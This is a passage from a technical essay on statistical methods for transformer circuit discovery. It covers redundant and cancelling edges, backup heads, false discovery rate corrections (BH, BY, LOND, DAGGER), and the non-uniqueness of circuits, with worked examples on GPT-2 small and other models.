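| Gaussian data, few neighbours | Not needed: patching measures an average change and adjusts for nothing |
| Independent observations | Depends on how the analyst samples prompts |
| Faithfulness condition | Can fail |

The impossibility result of Robins and colleagues does not apply to a network either, because it relies on possible hidden causes or an unknown order of the variables. Uhler and colleagues point out that when the order is known, finding the graph becomes a set of ordinary tests, one for each edge strength, and no longer requires the faithfulness condition.

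The condition still matters for circuits because circuit search measures an edge's effect at the output, often many layers later, and that effect depends on everything in between. The tests for a known order measure an edge's influence on the variable it points to. In a network this would be nearly pointless, since the wiring is known and almost every edge carries something. Circuit search measures at the output because its aim is to find which edges matter to the behaviour.

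ACDC deletes an edge after a single test in which removing it changes the output by less than τ, with all earlier removals still in place. This is safe only if removing any edge that the behaviour uses would change the output by at least τ in every state the search can reach. This condition is the counterpart of adjacency-faithfulness, and it is an assumption about the trained weights that the architecture does not guarantee.

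(Running PC itself on recorded activations would work badly. A language model's forward pass has no noise, so once the input is fixed every activation is fixed too. Given the input, any two heads are therefore trivially independent, even if one feeds the other.)

### Two heads that each suffice

Suppose heads A and B both send the start year to the same MLP, which needs it from only one of them. The score is 1 if the MLP receives the year and 0 otherwise.

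| Edge from A | Edge from B | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Clean | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 1 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |

Patching either edge on its own leaves the score unchanged. A method that scores each edge with all the others intact therefore gives both edges zero and drops both, and the resulting circuit scores 0. A greedy search does better because it keeps one of them. If it tests A's edge first, it removes that edge because the score doesn't change. B's edge is then the only route left, so patching it lowers the score by 1 and the search keeps it. If the search tests B's edge first, it keeps A's instead.

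More prompts would not prevent this error, because the first edge's effect is exactly zero in the state where the search tests it. Copying PC-stable would make the problem worse. If the search tested both edges in the same state and then removed them together, it would always lose both. Order-independence is useful in PC because simultaneous deletions are safe when the tests are correct and the faithfulness condition holds, but faithfulness does not hold here.

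The greedy search has made a mistake if the aim is to find every route to the behaviour, because its circuit is missing an edge. The circuit still reproduces the output perfectly, so it meets the aim of finding a small sufficient circuit, although it is not the only one.

Patching the two edges together would reveal them, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and a search over pairs would fail if a third head had the same role. Researchers can also use denoising, which starts from the corrupted run and restores clean values one at a time. The score then starts at 0, and restoring either edge raises it to 1. However, if the MLP needed both heads, restoring only one would have no effect.

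### Influences that cancel

Cancellation hides an edge when one component pushes the output in opposite directions along two routes. In the earlier example, the head's effect through MLP 11 cancels its direct effect on the output. This differs from redundancy, in which a second route makes up for the loss of the first.

ACDC would delete the edge into that head but keep both of its outgoing edges, because each has a large effect on its own. The circuit would then contain a head that influences the output by two routes but receives nothing from the prompt.

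The cancellation need not be exact, because any remainder below τ has the same result. The usual defence of the faithfulness condition therefore gives little assurance here. It holds that exact cancellation has probability zero when the strengths are drawn at random from a continuous range, but the search uses a threshold above zero and training does not draw weights at random. These theorems do not establish how often cancellation occurs in a language model, but there is direct evidence of redundancy.

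### Backup heads and self-repair

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reviews two 2023 findings about self-repair, the general term for a network compensating when part of it is disabled. Wang and colleagues, who mapped the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by hand, found backup "name mover" heads that become active only when the main name movers are disabled. McGrath and colleagues found that disabling a whole layer can cause later layers to compensate, which they called the Hydra effect.

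Backup heads can reverse a ranking of heads by importance. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the main name movers on IOI, they measured an effect of 0.14, against 0.74 for the backups, so the main heads seemed to matter less than their substitutes. They then averaged over runs in which they held some later components at their clean values, so that those components could not compensate. This raised the main heads' effect to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

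### Sorting edges by how they combine

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort edges by how the inputs to a component combine. In an AND gate the component needs all its inputs, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each contributes a share. They identify the gates by running the search from the clean run (noising) and from the corrupted run (denoising):

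| Gate | Corrupt one edge in a clean run | Restore one edge in a corrupted run | Where the edge turns up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | Large change | Almost none | Noising circuit only |
| OR | Almost none | Large change | Denoising circuit only |
| ADDER | Partial change | Partial change | Both |

Most circuit searches, including the standard forms of ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, use noising. According to this analysis, ACDC and Edge Pruning find only part of each OR gate, and EAP finds none of it.

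To check the sorting, Chen, Zhu and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component in GPT-2 small on IOI, repeating this 30 times per component. Removing one edge into an OR gate did little, which partly follows from how they had picked those edges. More informatively, removing a second edge added little damage in AND gates but much more in ADDER gates, as the definitions predict. When they compared an ACDC circuit with the hand-made one, the edges into an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, as one would expect if those heads were backups.

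They also ran each search under 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. Combining noising with denoising reduced the average difference in every case. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, it fell by about 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. Redundancy therefore plausibly causes some of the variation between runs.

I would treat the labels on individual edges with caution. An edge that is barely included in one search and barely excluded from the other is labelled AND or OR, even if its effect is additive. Chen, Zhu and colleagues give both circuits the same number of edges to limit this, but they give no error rate for the labels. The mix of gates also depends on the search method. ACDC returns roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while Edge Pruning returns far more ADDER edges. The scheme also omits some ways of combining inputs,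 such as XOR, where a component responds to either of two inputs but not to both.

### Patching sets of heads

*Slaying the Hydra* proposes a search that takes interactions into account from the start. It patches a set M of components together and pins some later components W, the witnesses, at their clean values. In the notation used above for edges, the effect on one pair of prompts is

Y(x) − Y(x; M ← x′, W ← x),

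where Y is now the raw score for the right answer minus that for the wrong one. The method averages this over many choices of M and W. Patching A and B together exposes two heads that are always active. Pinning deals with a backup that sits downstream and would otherwise switch on.

There are too many sets to try them all, so the search, JuntaLearner, learns which ones are worth trying. Each candidate has an adjustable number that controls how likely it is to enter a set. At each step, the program draws several sets, patches them, and uses gradients to raise the numbers of candidates that increase the effect. The sets start large and shrink in stages. The program then ranks the candidates by the gradients it recorded, and the top few form the circuit.

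Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested it on attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five tasks per model. They measured circuit faithfulness, "kill" (the share of task performance lost by patching the circuit itself) and "net" (kill minus the average damage to other tasks). Each score below is an average over the 15 combinations of model and task and over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits.

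| Method | Kill | Circuit faithfulness | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen per task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Patching one head at a time, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

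With one setting per model, the new search barely beats patching heads one at a time. Ranking heads by signed effect instead of absolute size improves the kill score by 0.08, and accounting for interactions adds another 0.01. Ranking by absolute size also promotes heads that work against the right answer. The top row has higher scores, but it overstates the method's performance because it uses whichever setting scored highest for each task and measure.

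Interactions make some difference within JuntaLearner, since starting from large sets gave better predicted scores on all three models than training on single heads throughout. Pinning all the witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama, and on Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered the other two. Yet pinning also put the name movers in GPT-2 small back in the expected order, so a ranking that fits the known mechanism better need not score better.

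The practical gain is speed on large models. Training on Llama-3.1-8B took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than patching. These experiments ranked whole heads rather than edges, and the ranking comes without error rates, so the analyst still has to choose a cutoff.

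## Controlling the false discovery rate over thousands of edges

A ranking of edges or heads still needs a cut-off. Multiple-testing rules set one based on the number of tests and the error rate the analyst will accept. The proofs behind these rules apply to any list of valid p-values, but for circuits it is hard to get valid p-values and to know how they depend on one another.

Suppose that the Greater-Than task uses 68 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and that a test at the 5% level detects each of the 68 with power 0.8. The test keeps 0.8 × 68, or about 54, real edges. It also keeps up to 5% of the other 32,423 edges, or about 1,621, so about 97% of the circuit is spurious. (An edge passes 5% of the time if its effect lies exactly at the margin and less often if its effect is smaller, so 1,621 is the worst case.)

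Even with a strict limit on the false positive rate, the share of absent edges that a search reports as present, most of a circuit's edges can be spurious. Shaska and Mitra (2025), in *Causal Link Discovery with Unequal Edge Error Tolerance*, give an algorithm for linear Gaussian data that keeps this rate below a chosen level at any sample size. But a rate of 1% over 32,423 edges still means 324 spurious edges, or 86% of the circuit.

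### Three rules and their cut-offs

Let N be the number of tests, α the target error rate, and p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍N₎ the sorted p-values.

- Bonferroni keeps every edge with a p-value of at most α/N. This holds the family-wise error rate at α.
- Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) finds the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/N and keeps the k edges with the smallest p-values. This holds the FDR at α under conditions discussed below.
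- Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) does the same with α/H in place of α, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For 32,491 edges, H is 10.97.

The reasoning behind BH is simple. With a cut-off of t, at most about Nt null edges pass on average. If k edges pass in all, the spurious share is at most about Nt/k, and setting that equal to α gives t = kα/N. With α = 0.05 and 60 edges kept, the cut-offs are:

| Rule | Cut-off for the p-value | Standard errors above the margin | Spurious edges expected |
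| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.05 | 1.64 | 1,621 |
| BH | 0.000092 | 3.74 | 3.0 |
| BY | 0.0000084 | 4.30 | 0.27 |
| Bonferroni | 0.0000015 | 4.67 | 0.05 |

P-values this small are hard to calculate reliably. The normal approximation is least accurate far out in the tail, especially if a few prompts produce most of an effect. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, and BH would accept edges with that p-value only if about 650 edges reached it. For BH to accept a circuit of 60 edges, more than 10,800 resamples are needed.

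Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applied the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure to the 28,512 head-to-head edges of GPT-2 small and kept 1,051 at an FDR of 5%. The scores come from the weights alone and measure how well the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. Because 47% of the pairs would have been significant when tested against a random alignment, Wang instead compared each pair with typical pairs of the same kind. A discovery is therefore a pair with unusually strong coupling, which need not play a part in any given behaviour.

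### How many prompts an edge needs

Take an edge with mean effect μ and standard deviation σ across prompts, and let τ be the margin. Define

c = σ/(μ − τ).

When the margin is zero, this is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. With n prompts, the test statistic is roughly normal with mean √n/c and standard deviation 1. If z is the number of standard errors that the rule demands, the probability of missing the edge is

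Φ(z − √n/c),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Power of 0.8 requires this to equal 0.2, which gives n = c²(z + 0.84)². The formula comes to 6.2c² prompts without correction, 21c² for BH, 26.5c² for BY and 30.3c² for Bonferroni.

BH therefore needs 3.4 times as many prompts as an uncorrected test. After that, extra strictness is fairly cheap: Bonferroni needs only 45% more prompts than BH, although it allows one-sixtieth as many spurious edges. The number of missing edges depends much more on c than on the choice of rule. With the BH cut-off for 60 edges, the probability of missing an edge is:

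| c | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 2,500 prompts | Prompts for power 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | under 1% | under 1% | 84 |
| 5 | 96% | 40% | under 1% | 525 |
| 10 | over 99% | 96% | 10% | 2,098 |

If the 68 real edges were split evenly among these three values of c, a search with 400 prompts would miss about 32 of them. (This allows for the cut-off becoming stricter when fewer edges pass.)

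Strong edges are much easier to detect. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation is often about half the mean, which gives c = 0.5 when the margin is zero. About a dozen prompts are then enough. The formula gives five, but the normal approximation fails for samples that small. A margin raises c, and c grows without limit as μ approaches τ. In the earlier example with τ = 0.010, two edges had a mean increase of 0.014 and standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.03, so c is 2.5 for the first and 7.5 for the second. They need about 130 and 1,180 prompts, respectively. With 50 prompts, the first edge had a p-value of 0.003, which passed a single test but would fail BH.

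Computation may be a tighter limit than the supply of prompts. Patching every edge on 525 prompts takes 17 million runs of the network.

### Why the tests depend on one another

All the tests use the same prompts, so if the sample includes many prompts on which the model is unusually confident, most of the measured effects will be too large. Edges into the same head also affect the output through that head, so a prompt on which later layers make little use of the head's output shrinks the effects of all these edges. Both mechanisms tend to produce positive correlations between the measured effects. Negative correlations can arise when two edges push a signed score in opposite directions, because a prompt that amplifies both will raise one effect and lower the other.

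Bonferroni and BY control their error rates under any dependence between tests. BH requires independence or positive regression dependence, which means, roughly, that a larger p-value for one null edge never makes smaller p-values more likely for the other edges. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet this condition if no null edge's statistic is negatively correlated with any other edge's.

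BH can exceed its target FDR when two-sided normal tests are correlated, contrary to what statisticians long believed. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, gave a counterexample, found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the FDR exceeds 1.04% at a target of 1%. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that at a target of 5%, the worst-case FDR is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. In the one-sided construction, the null statistics rise and fall together while the non-null statistics move in the opposite direction. This could happen in a transformer if chance variation in the sample raised the measured effects of null edges and lowered those of real ones.

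These are lower bounds on the worst case. The general upper bound for BH under any dependence is α × H, which is 55% for 32,491 edges and a 5% target (H = 10.97). Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, prove a bound that does not grow with the number of tests, provided that correlations decay with the distance between tests in a list. It does not help here because, in their calculations at the 5% level, the factor is around 15 when nearly all hypotheses are null, which is looser than 10.97 even with very small correlations. Edges into the same head would also have to be close together in the list, but grouping edges by one end tends to separate edges that share the other.

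The analyst can estimate the correlations, since patching gives an effect for every edge on every prompt. If they are mostly positive, BH on one-sided tests is a reasonable choice. If a proven guarantee matters, BY needs about a quarter more prompts, which seems worth it. In neuroscience, *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) applies BY to 6,320 possible directed connections among 80 neurons.

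*Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) improves on BY with a "closed" version that never keeps fewer edges and has the same guarantee. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of tests, so it would suit a shortlist of edges better than the whole graph.

### False discoveries inside the PC algorithm

BH and BY take one p-value per edge, but PC may produce several because it can test the same edge with many conditioning sets. Strobl and colleagues point out that one cannot simply pool these p-values, because it is unclear which of them belongs to which edge. Their method, PC-p, computes a single p-value for each edge and then applies BY.

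The natural p-value for the presence of an edge is the largest p-value from the tests on that edge. PC keeps an edge only if the two variables are dependent given every set it tries, so the null hypothesis is that at least one of those sets makes them independent. If the tests on an edge give 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, its p-value is 0.03. This is valid because the largest p-value can be small only if the p-value from the test where the variables really are independent is small too. But PC must have run that test, and wrongly deleting an edge earlier in the search can prevent it. This is why the proof for an earlier method of this kind assumed that no test misses a real dependence. Strobl and colleagues modify PC to reduce the problem. Li and Wang (2009) instead control the FDR during PC's search for edges, rather than afterwards.

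The same reasoning can apply to a circuit edge measured in two states, such as noising and denoising. If the edge must matter in both states, its p-value is the larger of the two. If mattering in either state is enough, its p-value is twice the smaller one. The second rule suits heads that can substitute for each other, since their edges show an effect only in denoising. The connection to PC is an analogy, but both rules are valid for any pair of p-values.

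Jahn and colleagues go further and prove a bound for finite samples that needs only a weak form of the faithfulness condition. For the output of their m-conservative PC algorithm, the expected false discovery rate is at most

(Δ + 1)α + p.

Here α is the significance level of the tests, and Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph. The algorithm first learns an undirected graph, which should join two variables whenever they remain dependent given all the others, and p is the probability that this step misses a link. With Δ = 3, α = 0.01 and p = 0.01, the bound is 5%. The factor Δ + 1 appears because the error measure also counts wrong edge directions, and correcting one false edge may mean deleting true edges that touch it.

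The theorem assumes linear relationships, Gaussian noise, no hidden common causes, and p-values that stay valid whether or not the first step has failed. It also limits how often influences may cancel. Conditioning on a common effect of two variables creates a dependence between them that can exactly offset the direct edge, which then drops out of the undirected graph. The number m sets how much cancellation is allowed. Every part of the true graph that has a single starting point and at least m edges must contain an edge that isn't cancelled this way. With m = 1, no edge may cancel. Larger values allow more cancellation but require many more tests.

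The algorithm corrects the error described earlier, in which ordinary PC keeps a spurious edge even with unlimited data. The following weights produce that case:

- X₂ = 0.5X₁ + noise
- X₃ = 0.8X₂ − 0.4X₁ + noise
- X₄ = 0.6X₂ − 0.3X₁ + noise

The influence of X₁ on X₃ through X₂ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the direct influence of −0.4 cancels it. The same happens for X₄. As before, PC deletes the edges linking X₁ to X₃ and X₄, and so keeps a false edge between X₃ and X₄. The m-conservative algorithm takes its conditioning sets from the undirected graph, where X₁ is still linked to both. It tests X₃ and X₄ given X₁ and X₂ together, finds them independent, and removes the false edge.

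The bound does not apply to a transformer, because activations are not linear functions of one another. The last MLP in GPT-2 small also has 157 neighbours, so the bound would be 158α + p even if the other assumptions held. A circuit discovery method can still fix the conditions of each test in advance, so that one wrong deletion cannot prevent a later test.

### Testing edges one after another

BH needs all the p-values before it can choose a cut-off, but ACDC decides on each edge before it tests the next. Online rules suit this kind of search because they set a level for each test using only the earlier results. One of the simplest is LOND. In the bounded version used in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, a 2018 simulation study, each of N tests starts with a level of α/N. The rule multiplies this by one more than the number of discoveries so far. Applied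 to ACDC, it would keep edge i if

pᵢ ≤ (α/N)(Kᵢ₋₁ + 1),

where Kᵢ₋₁ is the number of edges already kept. The first edge faces the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0000015. Once the search has kept 59 edges, the next one faces 0.000092, the same as BH for 60.

For the proof, suppose edge i is spurious. Given the earlier results, the search keeps it with probability at most (α/N)(Kᵢ₋₁ + 1). If the search keeps it, the final circuit has at least Kᵢ₋₁ + 1 edges, so this edge adds at most 1/(Kᵢ₋₁ + 1) to the spurious share. Multiplying these bounds shows that the edge adds at most α/N to the expected spurious share. Summing over at most N tests bounds the false discovery rate by α.

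The argument still holds when earlier decisions change the later hypotheses, as they do in ACDC. But each p-value must be valid given everything that came before, and reusing the same prompts violates this requirement. Using fresh prompts for every test would satisfy it, but would require at least 17 million prompts if c = 5.

Drawing one fresh batch of prompts for each receiving node would require fewer prompts. The analyst would measure all the edges into that node in the same state and test them all at the level earned by the end of the previous batch. The proof still works, with no assumption about dependence within a batch. With 157 receiving nodes and 525 to 758 prompts per batch, the design would use about 82,000 to 119,000 prompts. However, if two edges into the same node can substitute for each other, the search will remove both.

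In either design, the guarantee covers edges that were spurious when the search tested them. An edge that mattered at that point may no longer matter in the finished circuit.

*Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (Fisher, 2021) shows that both rules control the FDR when p-values depend positively on others nearby in the sequence. If every test uses the same prompts, however, the dependence is not local. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) gives a version of LOND that controls the FDR under any dependence. It replaces p-values with e-values, which are non-negative statistics whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An edge would pass if its e-value exceeded 1 divided by the LOND level, which is 649,820 for the first edge and 10,830 for the sixtieth. This could work for a sequence of hypotheses fixed in advance, such as the effect of each edge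 with all the others clean. It would not guarantee FDR control for ACDC on reused prompts, because the same data would be used both to choose and to test each hypothesis, and the average under the null could exceed 1.

### Hypotheses arranged in a graph

*DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) controls the FDR for hypotheses arranged in a directed acyclic graph, testing a hypothesis only after rejecting all of its parents. A network is also a directed acyclic graph, but this requirement does not fit circuit edges directly. An edge into a head can matter if just one of the head's outgoing edges matters, whereas DAGGER would require the search to keep all 76 outgoing edges of a head in layer 9 before testing any edge into it.

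Grouping edges by the node they enter meets the method's requirement that a parent hypothesis be false whenever any of its children is false. The parent hypothesis is that no edge into the node matters, and each child hypothesis is that one of those edges does not matter.

The parent needs its own p-value, which the Simes method computes from the p-values of its edges. For g edges, it takes the smallest value of g × p₍ₖ₎/k, where p₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest edge p-value. DAGGER's proof covers this method if the edge p-values are positively dependent. Patching all the edges into a head together would be quick but wrong, because two edges that each have no effect alone can have a large effect together.

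A head in layer 9 has 354 incoming edges. DAGGER's threshold for this group starts at 0.05 × 354/32,491, or 0.00054, and loosens slightly as other groups pass. If only one edge into the head is real, the Simes value is usually 354 times that edge's p-value, so the p-value must be below about 0.0000015, which is the Bonferroni cut-off. Grouping therefore does little to help detect a head's single real input. It also doesn't reduce the amount of patching, because Simes needs every edge's p-value.

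The procedure then tests edges in the passing groups at level α(k + G)/N, where k is the number of edges kept and G the number of groups. With 60 edges and 20 groups, the level is 0.00012, which is more lenient than BH because the groups also count as discoveries. An FDR of 5% over these 80 discoveries allows four false ones. If all four are edges, they make up 6.7% of the circuit.

In *Hypergraph Variable Selection with False Discovery Rate Control*, Organ, Kenney and Gu (2026) similarly object that DAGGER's FDR ignores that some hypotheses imply others. Their method lets the analyst select a set of variables without deciding which of them is responsible, and it counts a pair as about 0.42 of a discovery. A version for circuits would be useful when two attention heads can substitute for each other, but it would need a test for each pair, and their theory is for regression.

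### Separate prompts for the search and the test

The most practical way to handle an adaptive search is to divide the prompts in two. The analyst runs the search on one part, then uses the other part to test the edges the search kept. The list of hypotheses is fixed before testing and doesn't depend on the test prompts, so BH or BY can use the number of edges on the shortlist as N, instead of 32,491.

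In the running example, suppose the first stage tests every edge at the 5% level and the second applies BH to those that pass. For an overall power of 0.8, each stage needs a power of about 0.89. The first stage then uses 8.4c² prompts and keeps about 61 real and 1,621 spurious edges. The second uses 17.5c² prompts, with a p-value cut-off of 0.0017. The total is 26c² prompts, compared with 21c² for BH on the whole graph, but the number of patched runs falls by more than half because the second stage tests only 1,682 edges.

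EAP reduces the computation in the first stage much further. It scores every edge on every prompt, so a p-value for the average score is easy to compute. But that p-value applies to the linear approximation, which can be far from the patching effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that attribution patching underestimates the effect of one GPT-2 small head on IOI by a factor of 4.4, which moves the head from 7th place to 27th. It would therefore be safer to use EAP only to choose a generous shortlist and then patch those edges on new prompts. If all 68 real edges reach a shortlist of 1,000, BH with c = 5 needs about 325 prompts, or 325,000 patched runs instead of 17 million. The later patching can't recover any real edge that EAP leaves off the shortlist.

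An analyst who cannot patch the shortlist could still estimate how many edges would pass by chance. Listgarten and Heckerman (2007), in *Determining the Number of Non-Spurious Arcs in a Learned DAG Model*, repeat the whole search on shuffled data with no real connections. If a search keeps 68 edges on the real data and an average of 17 on the shuffled data, the estimated FDR is about 25%. For EAP, one could choose prompts at random, reverse the sign of every score on those prompts, average again, and count the edges that pass the original cut-off. Reversing all of a prompt's scores together preserves the dependence between edges and needs no new runs of the network. However, this method assumes that the scores of null edges are symmetric around zero, and the resulting estimate still applies to EAP scores, not patching effects.

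*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, a 2026 study of GPT-2 small, uses separate prompts for discovery and testing, and compares the chosen heads with random heads and with others from the same layer. It also describes an error that no correction for multiple tests would catch. A natural way to code the removal of one head instead removes a mixture of all the heads in the layer. The resulting effects correlated with the correct ones at only 0.057, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

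For ACDC, the natural second-stage test removes one edge at a time from the finished circuit, holding the rest fixed, and measures the increase in divergence on the new prompts. Its p-value comes from the t statistic given earlier. Applying BY to these p-values controls the share of kept edges whose removal from that circuit does too little damage. It does not account for real edges that the search already removed.

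Controlling the FDR does not justify deleting every edge that fails the test. If two edges in the circuit can substitute for each other, deleting either one alone has no effect, so both will fail, but deleting both would break the circuit. No FDR rule prevents this, because both null hypotheses are true. The analyst can check for it by deleting the failed edges together and measuring circuit faithfulness on a third set of prompts.

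## Whether there is one circuit to find

There may be no single circuit to find, because when two edges can substitute for each other, the search criterion accepts a circuit containing either one.

Identifiability is defined for a given model, behaviour (a distribution of prompts and an output measure), intervention (the values that removed edges carry) and criterion for accepting subgraphs. Let L(H) be the average distance between the full network's output and the output of a subgraph H. A criterion might accept every subgraph that has L(H) ≤ ε but would exceed ε if it lost any more edges. The circuit is identifiable if the criterion accepts exactly one subgraph when L(H) is known exactly for every subgraph, as it would be with unlimited data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical practice, gives a more general definition in which a single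 explanation must have the lowest error for a chosen set of questions, class of explanations and error measure. Explanations count as the same if they differ only in ways the analyst has agreed in advance to ignore.

The same network can therefore have an identifiable circuit under one criterion but not under another. If L(H) ≤ ε is the only requirement, a unique circuit is practically impossible, because the whole network meets it, and so does the network with one weak edge removed.

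### An ambiguity that interventions do not remove

Markov equivalence, the ambiguity in the PC algorithm's output, comes from observing without intervening. The gardener's notes on rain (R), wetness (W) and slipperiness (L) fit three different graphs. If the gardener hosed the path, it would become slippery but the weather would stay the same, which leaves only R → W → L.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for small random networks of on–off units. With two units hidden, recordings of the other units depend only on the product of the hidden units' reliabilities (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore cannot be distinguished from 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording. Setting one hidden unit by hand, once, is enough to tell such cases apart.

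In a circuit search, every such intervention is available from the start. For the two heads that each suffice, the four-row table of scores given earlier is already complete. Yet two circuits still qualify as "the smallest circuit that reproduces the output". This ambiguity comes from the criterion, since the data fully determine how the two heads combine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that for two interchangeable components like these, no preference that treats them alike can choose between them. A preference for small circuits treats them alike.

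### Enumerating every explanation of a small network

In a small enough network, one can list all the candidates and count how many pass. Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. They tested two strategies. The first, which they call where-then-what, is to find a circuit and then determine which algorithm it implements. The second is to start from a candidate algorithm and look for a part of the network that implements it.

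Neither strategy gave a unique answer. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarizes the results, several circuits reproduced the output without error, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms causally matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, selecting for both accuracy and minimality still left many incompatible circuits.

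An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows where such numbers come from. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. It has three hidden neurons:

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂
- h₂ = h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ − 2h₃ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Removing a neuron means setting it to zero. Of the eight subsets of hidden neurons, three give the right output on all four inputs: {h₁, h₂}, {h₁, h₃} and {h₁, h₂, h₃}.

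To interpret a circuit, treat each neuron as either active or silent. The neuron h₁ is active when at least one input is on (OR), and h₂ when both are (AND). One can also read a neuron in reverse, with silence standing for "true", so a circuit of two neurons has four readings. The gate that combines them is not fully determined either. No input makes h₂ active while h₁ is silent, so "OR and not AND" fits as well as "exactly one of OR and AND". That makes 4 × 2 = 8 interpretations. With three neurons there are eight readings, and five of the eight patterns of activity never occur, which gives 8 × 2⁵ = 256. Adding requirements one at a time changes the counts as follows:

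| Requirement added | Circuits | Interpretations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right output on all four inputs | 3 | 272 |
| Every neuron is needed | 2 | 16 |
| The gate is also right when someone sets the neurons by hand | 2 | 8 |
| "Active" always stands for "true" | 2 | 2 |

Minimality removes most of the interpretations, because spare neurons multiply them, but it leaves two circuits.

Starting from the algorithm gives a different result. Suppose the network computes OR and AND separately and then combines them. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input but gives some neurons the values they have on another. If the network runs on (1, 1), where the output is 0, and the neurons that supposedly hold AND get their values from (0, 1), the algorithm predicts an output of 1. Changing h₂ alone leaves the output at 0, while changing h₂ and h₃ together turns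 it to 1. The test therefore locates AND in the two neurons together, a result that neither minimal circuit gives. It still does not single out one algorithm, since a coarser one with OR as its only intermediate step passes its own interchange tests.

### Subsets of neurons in pretrained models

Researchers can also test every subset of components in a language model if they first narrow the search to a few. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 MLP neurons in models from three families. The models were given two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. The margin is the model's raw score for Scar minus its score for Simba.

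Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question, six by their measured effects and six by a gradient estimate. He then replaced their values at the last position in the prompt with those from the simpler question of who the film's main character is. A subset of the neurons counts as flipping the answer if the model then scores Simba above Scar. Twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped it.

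| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, flipped by two subsets with no neuron in common | Median size of smallest flipping subset | Median effect of all 12, as a multiple of the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1.89 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1.82 |

Disjoint alternatives thus existed for 17 of the 28 questions that the full group flipped. They were more common when the model was less confident, occurring for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 and 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. A one-sided Fisher exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.004. This is too low, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results and many of the same questions recur across the three models. Yavuz calls the link between confidence and disjoint alternatives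 exploratory.

Arithmetic probably explains much of it. The neurons' effects roughly add up (an additive model explains 84% to 90% of the variance), so for two separate subsets to each overcome the margin, the full group usually needs an effect at least about twice the margin. This is easier to reach when the margin is small, and Qwen, which has the smallest median effect relative to the margin, also has the fewest alternatives. The alternatives may simply be different sets of neurons whose effects add up to more than the margin, rather than backups that take over when another component fails.

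The results cover alternatives only within each group of 12, so the nine confident answers without disjoint subsets may have alternatives elsewhere in the model. The neurons in a flipping subset can change the answer, but they are not necessarily the circuit that produces it. Yavuz also identified the disjoint subsets from the scores of the first answer token, without checking what text the model would generate.

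The result also depends on the intervention. In a separate experiment on capital cities with Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%. Depending on the question, between 15 and 306 different minimal subsets of those neurons had at least half that effect. But giving the same neurons their values from other capital-city questions had almost no effect, which left little for any subset to account for.

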